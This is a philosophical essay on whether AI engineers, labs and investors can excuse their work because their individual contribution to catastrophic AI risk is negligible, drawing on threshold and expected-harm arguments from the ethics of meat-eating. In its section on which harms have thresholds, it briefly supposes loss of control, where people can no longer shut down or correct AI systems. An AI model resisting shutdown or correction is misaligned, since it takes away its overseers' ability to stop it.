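# Does a negligible contribution excuse a single AI developer, researcher or investor?

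## What is the excuse, and who uses it?

The inefficacy excuse is the claim that an act is permissible, or at least blameless, because it makes no difference, or almost none, to a harm. People have long used it to defend flying, eating meat and buying cheap clothes, where millions of small acts together do damage that no single act seems to do. It now comes up in artificial intelligence (AI) because some people who build the most capable systems believe those systems could cause a catastrophe.

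An engineer at a large AI company might think that the technology could end in disaster, and that she would vote to slow it down if she could. But thousands of people work on it, at her company and at its rivals. If she resigned, the next model would come out on the same day, or perhaps a day later, and be just as dangerous. She might conclude that her work changes nothing, so she does nothing wrong by keeping the job.

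### Four claims in one

That argument usually mixes several claims that depend on different facts. The engineer may mean that she adds to the danger, but by too little to matter, as a cup of water adds to a flood. She may instead mean that the outcome is overdetermined, so that if any one contributor dropped out, the rest would still be enough to cause it. Or she may mean that the company would hire somebody else to do the same work.

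Overdetermination and replacement are easy to confuse, because in both cases the catastrophe would happen with or without her. Suppose a project needs five chip designers and has exactly five. None of them is surplus, but if a sixth designer is waiting for a vacancy, any of the five can leave without stopping the project. Now suppose the project needs five designers and employs nine, and nobody else in the world has the skill. A designer who leaves can't be replaced, but the project still has enough people to continue. We can test the claim about replacement by looking at how long posts stay empty and how good the next candidate is, and the claim about overdetermination by looking at how many more people are already at work than the project needs.

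The engineer might also say, especially if she works on safety, that her work lowers the risk. This is a claim to do good, not an inefficacy excuse, because it requires her work to make a difference. It is the natural defence of a job like the one Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which was to help design the character of an AI company's model. Whole companies make the claim too. Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading developers, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Coxon described a staff who understood the risks and raced anyway, on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

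The claim to do good may well be true of some people, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that their contribution is negligible. An engineer who contributes too little to hasten a dangerous system presumably contributes too little to make it much safer, unless she can point to something that gives safety work more leverage, such as how few people do it. She can't consistently count her small share of the benefit while ignoring her small share of the harm.

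### Excuse or justification?

In everyday speech, an excuse is any reason people give in their own defence. Lawyers and moral philosophers use the word more narrowly, for a reason why someone is not to blame for an act that was wrong. They call a reason why the act was not wrong a justification. For example, a driver who speeds to get a bleeding passenger to hospital has a justification, while a driver who speeds because the speedometer has failed without warning has an excuse.

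*Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists five conditions that writers on responsibility have thought necessary for blame: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. Ordinary excuses deny knowledge or freedom ("I had no idea", "they made me do it"). An engineer who says her contribution is negligible knows what she is building and could find other work. She denies causality instead, claiming that nothing bad follows from her act and that the act is therefore not wrong. So people mostly offer the inefficacy excuse as a justification, despite its name.

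This matters to anyone who still has a decision to make, because excuses apply to past actions. The driver with the failed speedometer escapes blame for yesterday, but once he knows about the fault, it would be wrong for him to drive the same way tomorrow. An engineer deciding whether to sign a contract needs to know that signing is permissible, and an excuse in the narrow sense can't establish that. She might fall back on a weaker plea, that the work is wrong but one contributor among thousands deserves hardly any blame. That may be true, but it gives her no reason to carry on.

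Nobody needs either defence unless AI developers together impose a risk that they have no right to impose. If building advanced AI is worth its dangers, the engineer can say so, and the size of her part is irrelevant. Whether it is worth them is a separate and bitterly contested question. Someone who answers the charge of contributing by pointing to the diseases that AI will cure is addressing that question.

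### Making a difference, and expecting to

The counterfactual difference of an act is how the outcome with the act differs from the outcome without it. For the engineer, the outcome without it is what would actually happen if she left, including the work of any replacement. She can rarely know that difference in advance, but she can try to estimate the expected harm by multiplying the size of each possible harm by the probability that the act brings it about, then adding up the results.

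Here is an example with invented numbers. A year of the engineer's work raises the probability of an accident that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000, say from 5 per cent to 5.001 per cent. It also raises the probability of a lesser accident, one that kills a thousand people, by 1 in 1,000. The expected harm of her year is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 + 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 + 1 = 11 deaths.

The chance that her year of work makes the difference in either accident is about 0.1 per cent, so she will almost certainly cause no deaths. Yet few people would take a job that they expected to kill eleven strangers a year. Someone who almost certainly makes no difference can still do grave expected harm, because a very large harm can make up for a very small probability. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued that calculations like this one count against contributors wherever harm occurs once a threshold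 is reached. But most of the eleven expected deaths depend on the 1 in 100,000 figure, which is made up. If it were 1 in 100 billion, the large accident would contribute a hundred-thousandth of an expected death.

### A lab, an engineer and an investor

The excuse varies with who makes it, because contributors differ in how much they contribute and in how their contribution affects the risk. Three kinds of contributor cover most of the range.

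Only a handful of companies, or labs, develop the most advanced models. Each lab decides what to train and when to release it, so its decisions lead almost directly to the system that might do the damage. It also affects its rivals, who speed up when it does and learn from what it publishes. A lab with a fifth of the field can hardly call its contribution negligible. A stronger excuse is that the other labs would build the same systems anyway, and Anthropic's safety policy has made some allowance for that argument.

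An engineer is one of thousands, and her work contributes to the risk indirectly, through the lab. She improves a training method, which lets the lab finish a model slightly sooner or make it slightly more capable. Executives release the model, and then someone misuses it or it escapes control. Her improvement can stop making a difference at any point along the way. For example, the team may drop the method, or a colleague may find the same improvement a week later.

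An engineer also has influence beyond her code, and it may be the larger part of what she does. She trains juniors, lends the company her reputation and can resign publicly. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the statement in which Coxon described his three years of research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a large amount of data. According to Alberto's *The Singularity Paradox*, the statement had 140 million views about a day after Coxon posted it. It is unclear whether it slowed anything down, but his influence on the public argument was out of proportion to his share of the research.

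An investor with a small holding is the least directly involved. If he buys newly issued shares, the lab gets his money and can spend it on chips and salaries. If he buys existing shares, his money goes to the previous owner, and the lab gains only through a higher share price, which lets it raise capital more cheaply and makes the stock it pays employees worth more. If he stays out, another buyer will probably take his place. His stake is also tiny. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At that price, $10,000 buys one part in 200 million of the company. He will find it harder to plead ignorance, however, because the prospectus has to disclose the company's risks, and Nolan thought these might include existential ones.

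### Do people really reason this way?

It is easy to find AI developers who hold the first half of the engineer's position, that the technology may be disastrous. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where alignment means the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. After Coxon resigned, Nolan reported, Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who like Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, wrote that concern rises with seniority, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

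Evidence for the second half, the appeal to smallness, is patchier. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article in the journal *AI and Society*, addresses AI developers' excuses directly and argues that developers are central to the business of AI yet marginal as moral agents, and that this is indefensible. The article considers earlier interviews with developers alongside the work of Dennis Thompson and Helen Nissenbaum on "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is answerable when many people had a part in something. Its value as evidence therefore depends on those interviews.

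Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia for *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, a study that the article cites. A third came from universities, a third from the public sector and a third from companies. They spread responsibility across the powerful bodies that set the terms of their work, the users of the product and the AI systems themselves, and kept a constrained share for themselves.

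Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, heard something similar from 27 AI engineers, who consistently acknowledged harms but nearly always thought addressing them was someone else's job. One compared the work to making a machine that makes pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. Another, who built machine translation demos, thought the client who deploys the service was ultimately responsible for biased output. He seemed to Widder and Nafus to be stating what he took to be facts rather than excusing himself. They connect the engineers' attitude with modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that nobody has to know the details of anyone else's.

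These interviews support the inefficacy excuse less than they first seem to. The pipe-machine engineer claims that the guns are somebody else's business, not that they would exist anyway, and a person whose work made an enormous difference could claim the same. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of the ways AI escapes accountability, likewise describes how shared roles dilute accountability until no single actor is answerable. Who is answerable is a separate question from who makes a difference. The engineers were also discussing concerns such as biased translations and military customers, rather than human extinction.

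Tricia Griffin interviewed more than 40 developers for a doctoral thesis. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says that "the plausible deniability of only having contributed a small piece" makes it easier to go along, and that companies gain by treating developers as "replaceable cogs". This is her diagnosis as an observer, not a developer's own argument.

The best first-person account of someone working through the argument is an essay by Andy Matuschak, who designs experimental software interfaces with money from patrons. In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), he wrote that he would not feel comfortable working on AI capabilities directly, but that he had ideas for a reading tool built on a language model and worried about speeding up a reckless field. Until then, he wrote in his working notes, *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (2023),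 he had filed AI risk under "someone else's problem", much like nuclear non-proliferation. When he raised the worry in San Francisco, one person told him, a little sheepishly, "you're just not that important!", reasoning that the field was already moving so fast that nobody would notice any acceleration he caused.

Matuschak agreed about his direct counterfactual impact, but he then used the same method to count his indirect effects. Young designers look up to him and might turn their careers towards AI, start-ups copy his work, and the copies draw in more investment. He concluded that these effects add up to more harm than his first estimate allowed. He also tried a different kind of reply. He distrusted the thought that one is "just one small drop in a big ocean", and asked what would happen if everybody followed the same rule. He judged the reading tool acceptable for the time being, with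 many caveats. He resolved to publish AI-based work only where he expected significant social benefit, and to stay away from projects such as self-driving cars until displaced workers had better protection. He therefore restricted his work considerably even though he accepted that his direct effect was negligible. His case is mild, though, because he was building on other people's models, not training them.

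The clearest sign of the excuse inside the labs comes from Coxon, who rejects it. Nolan quotes him asking his former colleagues, "Should you put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'". This is the overdetermination argument, and Coxon evidently expected researchers to recognise it as their own. But according to 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese commentary on interviews in New York Magazine, his own job at first felt much like other mathematical research, and the philosophical questions seemed like something to leave to other people. That is closer to what Widder and Nafus heard than to a calculation of impact.

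People also cite the small effect of individual workers as an argument against leaving. In *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum exchange that began with a plea to quit, one commenter warned that workers who went on strike now would merely lose their jobs, and asked others to consider "the marginal impact of the action of a few workers". Another reply was that humanity has a better chance if concerned staff stay, so that many of them can later press for a pause together. This second argument depends on the effect of a group rather than of a lone worker. By Nolan's account, more than 1,300 employees of leading labs acted together in July 2026 by signing a letter that called for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

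Examples of investors using this excuse are harder to find. Matuschak called venture capital "an almost pure force of acceleration" and thought that few investors gave the ethics of AI much weight. If he is right, many of them have not felt the need for an excuse.

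## If catastrophe comes at a threshold, how much harm should one contributor expect to do?

The standard reply to the inefficacy excuse comes from an argument about eating meat. In the 1970s the philosopher Peter Singer claimed that every new vegetarian lowers the demand for meat and so spares some animals a life on a factory farm. Critics answered that losing one customer among millions does not affect how many animals farmers rear. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, Singer (1980) conceded that a single customer probably changes nothing, but denied that this weakened the case for giving up meat. He argued that if very large numbers of vegetarians would shrink the industry, there must be points at which one more of them closes a farm or stops one from opening. He did not know where those points lie. But if one new vegetarian in 10,000 has this effect and so saves 100,000 birds, someone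 who judges acts by their likely consequences should value each new vegetarian's chance of doing so as highly as the certainty of saving ten birds.

*Puppies, Pigs, and People* (Norcross 2004) applies the argument to one person's decision to stop eating chicken. It supposes that 250 million Americans eat 25 chickens a year each, and that the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 of them give up chicken, and then by 250,000 birds a year. One person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, which is worth the same as sparing 25 for certain, the number she used to eat. If it took more people to make the industry respond, her chance of making a difference would be smaller, but the difference would be proportionally larger.

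Norcross compared her position to an airline's. The chance that a plane will need its life jackets and emergency exits in a given week is far below 1 in 10,000, yet people would be outraged to learn that an airline had knowingly flown it for a week with broken ones. Derek Parfit, whose work prompted much of this debate, made a similar point about engineers who design nuclear reactors.

Norcross added that a new vegetarian who doesn't complete a group of 10,000 still helps it fill sooner, so the industry cuts production sooner. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who says that without her the next model would come out a day later. If that model is going to kill everyone, and would do so a day later without her, her work takes a day of life from each of about eight billion people, or some 22 million years altogether.

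### Kagan's butcher

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gave the argument its fullest form. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. The butcher doesn't care whether he has sold 7, 13 or 23, so most purchases have no effect on the order. But the purchase that completes a set of 25 sends him to the telephone, and the farm raises and slaughters 25 more birds. If the shop had a light that turned from green to yellow after the 24th sale, a customer could buy while it was green and harm nothing. No shop has such a light. All she knows is that she has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering 25 deaths, and

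1/25 × 25 = 1.

She should expect to cause the death of one chicken whatever the size of the crate, just as if the butcher ordered birds one at a time. If the butcher ordered 144 chickens after every 144 sales, she would have a smaller chance of causing a larger harm, but the expected number of deaths would still be one.

Kagan then corrects this story, because a customer's effect depends on the day's total rather than her place in the queue. Suppose 67 people buy a chicken that day, so the butcher orders two crates. The 50th customer triggered the second order, but if she had stayed at home, the 51st would have become the 50th and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. None of the 67 made a difference. If exactly 50 people had bought a chicken, all 50 would have been pivotal, since the butcher would have ordered only one crate if any one of them had stayed at home. So a customer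 makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If she has no information about the total, the chance of that is again 1 in 25 and the expected harm is again one chicken.

Sometimes the customer will know how many other people are buying. Kagan imagines a chicken lovers' society that telephones her with proof that exactly 66 others will buy chickens today, so she knows that hers will be the 67th and will change nothing. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their consequences, has no objection to her buying it, unless her example encourages others.

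### From the butcher to any pattern of harm

The butcher is a tidy case, because each order is the same size as the number of sales that sets it off. But the reasoning also works for untidy patterns. Write H(k) for the harm that occurs when k people act. Then H(k) − H(k − 1) is the harm that the kth act adds. Add up these increments from the first act to the nth:

[H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(n) − H(n − 1)] = H(n) − H(0).

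Every term except H(n) and H(0) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so those terms cancel. Now take one contributor who has no idea how many of the other n − 1 people will act, and who thinks every number from 0 to n − 1 equally likely. Her act is equally likely to add any of the n increments, so the harm she should expect to do is their sum divided by n:

expected harm = [H(n) − H(0)] / n.

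H(0) is the harm that occurs if nobody acts. When H(0) is zero, the expected harm of one act equals the average harm per act, which is the total harm divided by the number of acts.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Five labs are each deciding whether to release a certain kind of model. The first release does no damage, the second leads to 10,000 deaths, the third and fourth add none, and the fifth brings the total to 100,000.

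| Labs that release | Total deaths | Deaths added by the last release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 90,000 |

A lab with no idea what the other four will do should expect its own release to cause (0 + 10,000 + 0 + 0 + 90,000)/5 = 20,000 deaths, a fifth of the total. In three of the five cases, it would cause none. Moving the steps to other rows would not change the expected number of deaths, as long as the total stayed at 100,000.

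Few people are that ignorant. The engineer knows that thousands of others are already at work, so she can rule out being the first. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell 2022) deals with the same problem for shoppers, who can be confident that Americans will eat between 9 and 10 billion chickens in a year but not where in that range the total will fall. If every total in the range is equally likely, the expected effect of one more purchase on production is the difference between production when 10 billion are eaten and production when 9 billion are eaten, divided by a billion. This is the average effect over only the range the shopper is unsure about. Likewise, if the engineer is sure only that between 9,000 and 10,000 people will work on the technology, her expected harm is [H(10,000) − H(9,000)]/1,000. This matches the average harm per person across the whole enterprise only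 if harm rises as fast over that range as it does overall.

A contributor's expected harm equals the average only because she doesn't know whether her contribution will make a difference. Once she knows that it is superfluous, her expected harm falls to zero. The result is therefore different from a rule for sharing out blame, on which each of n people answers for one nth of the harm. Kagan rejects that rule, using an example from Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives although four would have been enough. If each of the five could claim five lives, any of them would have a good reason to join the group rather than go elsewhere and save one person who will otherwise die. That is wrong, because the fifth rescuer adds nothing.

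### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is therefore that contributors don't know how close they are to a threshold. In the example of the five labs, a lab adds no deaths if it knows that exactly three others will release, and 90,000 if it knows that all four will. Hedden points out in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that learning more will usually lower a contributor's expected harm, because thresholds are few and most people are nowhere near one, though it will raise the expected harm for the rare person at a threshold. Buffers can provide this kind of knowledge by making it nearly certain that the next threshold is far off.

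The derivation also assumes that other people's acts don't depend on one's own. It compares a lab releasing with the same lab not releasing, and holds the other four labs' actions fixed. Real labs respond to each other, so this can make the estimate of a lab's expected harm too low or too high. A release may provoke a rival into making another, which adds two steps of harm rather than one, or it may replace a release the rival would otherwise have made, which adds none. I expect the assumption to fail more often for labs, which watch each other closely, than for people buying chicken.

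Isaacs and colleagues add that the averaging argument works only if the acts themselves affect the amount of harm. In a case they call Newcomb's Chicken, a very reliable predictor studies your social media history and produces two chickens if it expects you to buy one, but only one chicken if it expects you not to. More chickens suffer when people buy, but no purchase causes any suffering, because the predictor has already acted. Similarly, an engineer might say that the number of people in her field and the danger both rise because computers get cheaper. If that were the whole explanation, she couldn't infer her own effect from the average harm per engineer. But it can't be the whole explanation if the engineers are building the dangerous systems.

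Someone can accept the argument without being a consequentialist. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) observe in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* that it needs only two ideas. The first is that we have moral reasons to benefit people and not to harm them, which are stronger when the benefit or harm is greater. The second is that a possible benefit or harm should count for more the more likely it is. Someone who also thinks harming people is worse than failing to help them can accept both ideas, and will then give an expected harm more weight than an equal expected benefit.

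### Why dividing by n doesn't help

Contributors usually do some good as well, and Kagan's calculation includes it. Let B be the total harm that n acts do, and g their total benefit. Suppose each act yields an equal part of the benefit, g/n, for certain, and has a 1 in n chance of triggering the whole of the harm. Then the expected value of one act is

(1/n)(g/n − B) + ((n − 1)/n)(g/n) = g/n − B/n.

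Kagan's printed formula adds B/n instead of subtracting it. That must be a slip, because B is the size of the harm and he concludes that the act is bad when B is greater than g.

If an enterprise's total harm B is greater than its total good g, then B/n is greater than g/n for any number of contributors n. When 10,000 people take part in such an enterprise, each does, in expectation, a ten-thousandth of the harm and a ten-thousandth of the good, so each contribution is slightly bad on balance. A contributor who weighs her ten-thousandth of the danger against all the diseases that AI might cure has divided the harm among the contributors but not the good.

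Splitting the benefits equally is a simplification. An engineer may do more good than her colleagues, so her balance could be positive even if the enterprise is bad overall. But she would need a reason to think she is unusual. If everyone expects to do the average harm, the individual balances add up to g − B, so they can't all be positive when the enterprise is bad. Under the argument's assumptions, the average contributor does net good exactly when g is greater than B.

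### Harms too small to notice

Everything so far assumes that some act tips the outcome, but some harms seem to have no such act. The best-known example is Parfit's case of the harmless torturers, which Nefsky retells in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. A machine with a thousand settings gives a victim electric shocks, and each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one notch. One notch raises the voltage too little for the victim to feel any change, but by the last notch he is in agony. Each torturer can say that the pain would have been just as bad without her. If she is right, her chance of making a difference is zero. Her expected harm is then also zero, however bad the total, and cannot be grounds for condemning her.

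Parfit thought that a harm can be real even if nobody can perceive it. Kagan accepts this for some harms, but he finds it hard to believe that a pain can get worse without feeling worse. He argues instead that the case is impossible as described. At setting 0, the victim would say he is not in pain. If each setting feels exactly the same to him as the one before, he must give the same answer at every setting, including the last, where by hypothesis he is in agony. So his answer must change at some setting, and there the extra notch made a difference to how he felt. The change might be slight. For example, if he were asked a hundred times, he might report mild discomfort eleven times instead of ten. But if there is such a change, the case is like that of the butcher's shop, because each torturer has a chance of turning the notch that hurts. Kagan concludes that every case of this kind is a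 triggering case.

Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that Kagan's argument ignores the paradox of the heap, or sorites. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, yet a million grains make a heap. Philosophers disagree about where that reasoning goes wrong, and many deny that the heap begins at a particular grain. Barnett explains in *No Free Lunch* that Nefsky divided Kagan's argument into two versions. The version without the victim's answers goes from "no pain" to "agony" in small steps and assumes that there must be a sharp boundary, which is the point in dispute. Adding the answers does establish a sharp change, but only in what the victim says, and his reports may not match his sensations perfectly. Hedden notes that tissue damage might affect what he says without affecting what he feels.

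Kagan partly anticipated this. In a footnote he says that he isn't trying to solve the paradox of the heap, which concerns whether one grain can turn a non-heap into a heap, not whether one grain can make any perceptible difference. Still, he relies heavily on what the victim would say, and I think Nefsky is right that those reports can't support his argument.

Hedden reaches Kagan's conclusion without them. His premise is that "exactly as painful as" is transitive, like "exactly as tall as". If one state is exactly as painful as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. So if every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, and it isn't. At least one notch must therefore change how painful the state is, though the victim may be unable to tell which. Being indistinguishable is not transitive,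 because differences too small to detect can add up to one that anybody would notice.

Hedden thinks this argument does not ignore the paradox of the heap, because the paradox depends on yes-or-no words with blurred edges, such as "heap" or "painful". There may well be no single notch that takes the victim from "not in pain" to "in pain". But what matters morally is how much pain he is in, and the claim that neighbouring settings are *exactly* as painful as each other is not intuitive once we distinguish it from the claim that they are almost equally painful.

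Hedden argues that a difference in pain can matter even if the victim can't detect it. His example is an animal that feels many levels of pain but can tell two apart only when one is very slight and the other very intense. Moving it from moderate to intense pain would surely be bad for it, even though it could not notice the change.

I find Barnett's argument the hardest to resist. It uses another of Parfit's cases, in which each person can add a pint of water to a cart that supplies 10,000 thirsty travellers, giving each traveller one extra drop. Suppose, as defenders of the excuse do, that one drop more or less never affects anybody's suffering. Now imagine the travellers on a staircase of 10,000 steps, where the canteen on the first step holds one drop, the one on the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Before they drink, the traveller at the bottom moves to the top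 and everyone else moves down a step. The others each lose one drop, which by assumption makes none of them worse off, while she gains almost a pint, so total suffering should fall. But there is still one traveller on every step, with the same canteens, so if the travellers are all clones, total suffering is the same as before. After 10,000 such moves, each supposedly an improvement, everybody is back where they started.

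The solution is to accept that a drop can matter. Barnett assumes only that if one person suffers much less and nobody suffers more, there is less suffering overall. He doesn't need a chain of questions about pain or a precise measure of total suffering.

The dispute is still open. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls the approach of Kagan and Norcross untenable for the reasons Nefsky gave. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, holds that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but did not show his conclusion to be false. That seems right to me, and Hedden and Barnett have since supplied better arguments for Kagan's conclusion.

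If some notches do hurt, then the torturers' harm adds up like any other and the g/n − B/n result applies to them. Nefsky has objected that this excuses them too easily. In a 2019 survey article, she supposes that each of a thousand torturers adds, in expectation, a fifth of a barely perceptible difference to one victim's pain, and gets something clearly pleasant in return, such as a back massage. Each seems to do more good than harm. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post about the survey, replies that in that case the torturers together gain more than their victim suffers. It troubles us that many small pleasures could outweigh one person's agony, but it would be just as troubling if a single torturer turned the dial all the way and a thousand people enjoyed the massages. Someone who worries that slight conveniences from AI for billions of people might count as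 outweighing some people's deaths is likewise objecting to how we compare g with B, which has nothing to do with the number of contributors.

### Which AI harms have a threshold?

Human extinction is much more like Kagan's example of a village that fishes a small lake than like the torture machine. Up to a point, each extra fish the villagers take makes no difference, because the stock recovers. Past that point the stock collapses and everyone goes hungry. An engineer's improvement to a training method may likewise improve the best systems too little for anyone to notice. But the harm we care about is people dying, and a death is never too small to notice. If everyone would live with no contributions and everyone would die with enough of them, then at some point one more contribution must cause at least one death. The same reasoning works with probabilities, if each contribution slightly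 raises the chance of extinction instead of directly triggering it. The risk may rise smoothly or in steps, but either way at least one contribution must add to it.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built, is a little harder to classify. It could happen gradually, as companies and governments hand over one decision after another, and, as with a heap, there may be no particular decision at which humans lost control. But Hedden's answer to the heap still applies, because how much people can still do matters more than what we call the result. Many of the details also have fairly sharp thresholds. For example, an attempt to shut a system down either works or fails, and one more improvement to the system could change the outcome.

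Some gradual harms do resemble the torture machine. Suppose people slowly lose trust in what they read online as machines write more of it. One extra article has no noticeable effect on anybody's trust, much as each factory in Kagan's example of smoke darkening the sky adds at most a single particle to what any one person sees. The slow loss of a skill that people no longer practise is similar. A contributor to harms like these can argue that her own effect is imperceptible, which a contributor to extinction can't, but this excuse works only if Hedden and Barnett are wrong.

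A contributor might have a better defence, which is that such changes are mixed. Each further step in automating translation, for example, helps some people and puts others out of work, and it may leave the world neither better nor worse nor exactly as good as before. Hedden thinks climate change may be like this, and he accepts that a long series of such steps can then take the world from good to bad even though no single step makes it worse. His example is a torture machine that alternates between burning and throbbing pain as the intensity rises, so that no setting is clearly worse than the one before.

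Even so, Hedden argues that a torturer who has no idea how many others will flip their switches should leave hers alone. Flipping it replaces a 1 in n chance of the best outcome, in which nobody flips, with a 1 in n chance of the worst, in which everybody does, and leaves the chance of every outcome in between unchanged. He adds that the original torturers face the same choice, so someone who rejects his view of "exactly as painful as" still has a reason not to flip. In practice, a contributor can rule out the extremes because she knows that many other people are already taking part. The argument still works for her if she thinks every number of other contributors in some range is equally likely, and if the outcome at the top of that range is clearly worse than at the bottom.

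## When is one person's expected harm far below the average?

A contributor should expect to do the average harm only if she can't tell how close the total is to a threshold. The philosopher Mark Budolfson thinks people often can tell. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (2018), he argued that Singer, Norcross and Kagan all ignore what we know about the systems we contribute to, and that this knowledge can bring one person's expected effect close to zero.

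### The T-shirt seller

Budolfson's example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. The shirts cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 at the start of each month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. If Richard sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month.

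A customer who knows all this is thinking of buying a shirt. Her purchase affects how many Richard prints only if exactly 18,000 other people buy one that month. Budolfson says the chance of this is far below 1 in 5,000, so she should expect her purchase to add essentially no shirts.

We can put a number on it. Suppose that other people's purchases follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, so that about 95 per cent of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of exactly 18,000 other purchases is about 1.2 in 100 billion. Her expected effect is

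0.000000000012 × 5,000 = 0.00000006,

or 6 shirts for every 100 million purchases like hers. Now take a customer who knows only that Richard's thresholds are 5,000 sales apart, and who thinks every total between one threshold and the next equally likely. Her expected effect is 1/5,000 × 5,000 = 1 shirt. Richard runs his business in the same way in both cases. The customers differ only in what they know.

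So the excuse depends on knowing that one is far from a threshold, not just that the system has slack. If the gaps between Richard's thresholds were wider and his print runs grew to match, a customer who didn't know how close sales were to a threshold would still have an expected effect of one shirt, as with the butcher's crates. Waste alone doesn't excuse anyone either. Suppose Richard always printed last month's sales plus 5,000. After a month of 15,000 sales he would print 20,000 shirts and burn about as many as before, but each extra sale would add one shirt to the next print run.

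The informed customer's knowledge also has to be precise and almost certainly correct. If the standard deviation were 1,500 instead of 500, her expected effect would be 0.18 shirts, about three million times larger. Now suppose she trusts the bell curve but allows a 1 per cent chance that something has changed, such as a celebrity wearing the shirt, and that sales could now be anywhere between 15,000 and 20,000. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 shirts to her expected effect, which is far more than the original figure. In general, if a contributor would do the average harm if she were wrong about the buffer, her expected harm is at least the average multiplied by the probability that she is wrong. To claim that her expected harm is only a millionth of the average, she must be at least 99.9999 per cent sure that she is right about the buffer.

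### Are real buffers like Richard's?

Budolfson thinks the meat supply chain has slack, or buffers, at every stage. Some meat goes out of date in a wholesaler's locker or on a supermarket shelf and ends up as dog food or animal feed. He says the reliability of these buffers matters more than their size. If we can be sure they exist all along the chain, the chance that one purchase affects the number of animals becomes "nearly infinitesimal". He also denies that a rare large effect makes up for the small chance. Even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly respond, because they mostly raise as many animals as their land and budget allow.

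Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, and that Kagan had already allowed for thresholds that are few and far between. He thinks the point about ranchers holds only in the short run. Lower profits this year leave a rancher with less money for next year's herd, discourage newcomers, and may lead somebody to switch to sheep. Any one purchase is very unlikely to have such an effect, but the effect would be large.

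Hedden's main reply is that shoppers don't know what Richard's customer knows. Budolfson tells us Richard's sales record and the exact number that would make him print more. Hedden says he doesn't know even roughly how many chickens the world eats in a year, and that not even industry experts could say roughly where the thresholds lie, especially in the long run. A shopper who knows only that buffers exist has almost no idea how far she is from the next threshold.

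Hedden concedes, though, that argument alone cannot settle the matter, because expected harm depends on a person's evidence. He also concedes that this evidence sometimes excuses us. If everybody refused to produce food, we would starve, but Hedden may decline to farm because he knows that the world is not close to running out of farmers.

Hedden makes the other concession in a footnote, and it matters more for organisations that plan ahead. A person who doesn't know the total or the thresholds might still have reason to think that somebody is keeping the total far from any threshold. Richard, for example, may have arranged his business so that sales never come near 18,000. Hedden doubts that this happens in farming, where many producers work independently and none of them controls world output or cares much about it. It is easier to imagine in a single company with a planning department.

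### What the meat market shows

In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), the economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman distinguish stock that a firm runs down before it reorders, such as a warehouse of eggs, from waste that stays the same whether sales are high or low, such as the chickens a firm loses because tracking them would cost too much. Running down stock is an ordinary triggering case, with a threshold the size of a delivery. Constant waste doesn't change the effect of one more purchase. Unsold meat could even mean that the shop has over-ordered and is about to cut back.

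McMullen and Halteman also explain how a small fall in demand can affect a farm when most farmers produce all they can. Most farmers accept a lower price, but competition keeps some of them close to quitting, and these farmers respond. A typical large grower raises 329,000 chickens a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay a delivery to one grower by a day, a purchase has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds. They conclude that in the long run each chicken bought leads to nearly one more chicken raised.

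The figure of 900 birds comes from industry data, but the 1 in 900 chance rests on the assumption that the shopper is no further from a threshold than anybody else, which Budolfson disputes. Their point about stock answers him better. A chicken that nobody buys today is still in the shop tomorrow and may reduce the next order, or the one after that, so a purchase that misses one threshold still brings the next one closer. Budolfson excluded this from his own example by stipulating in a footnote that Richard's shirts disintegrate after a month.

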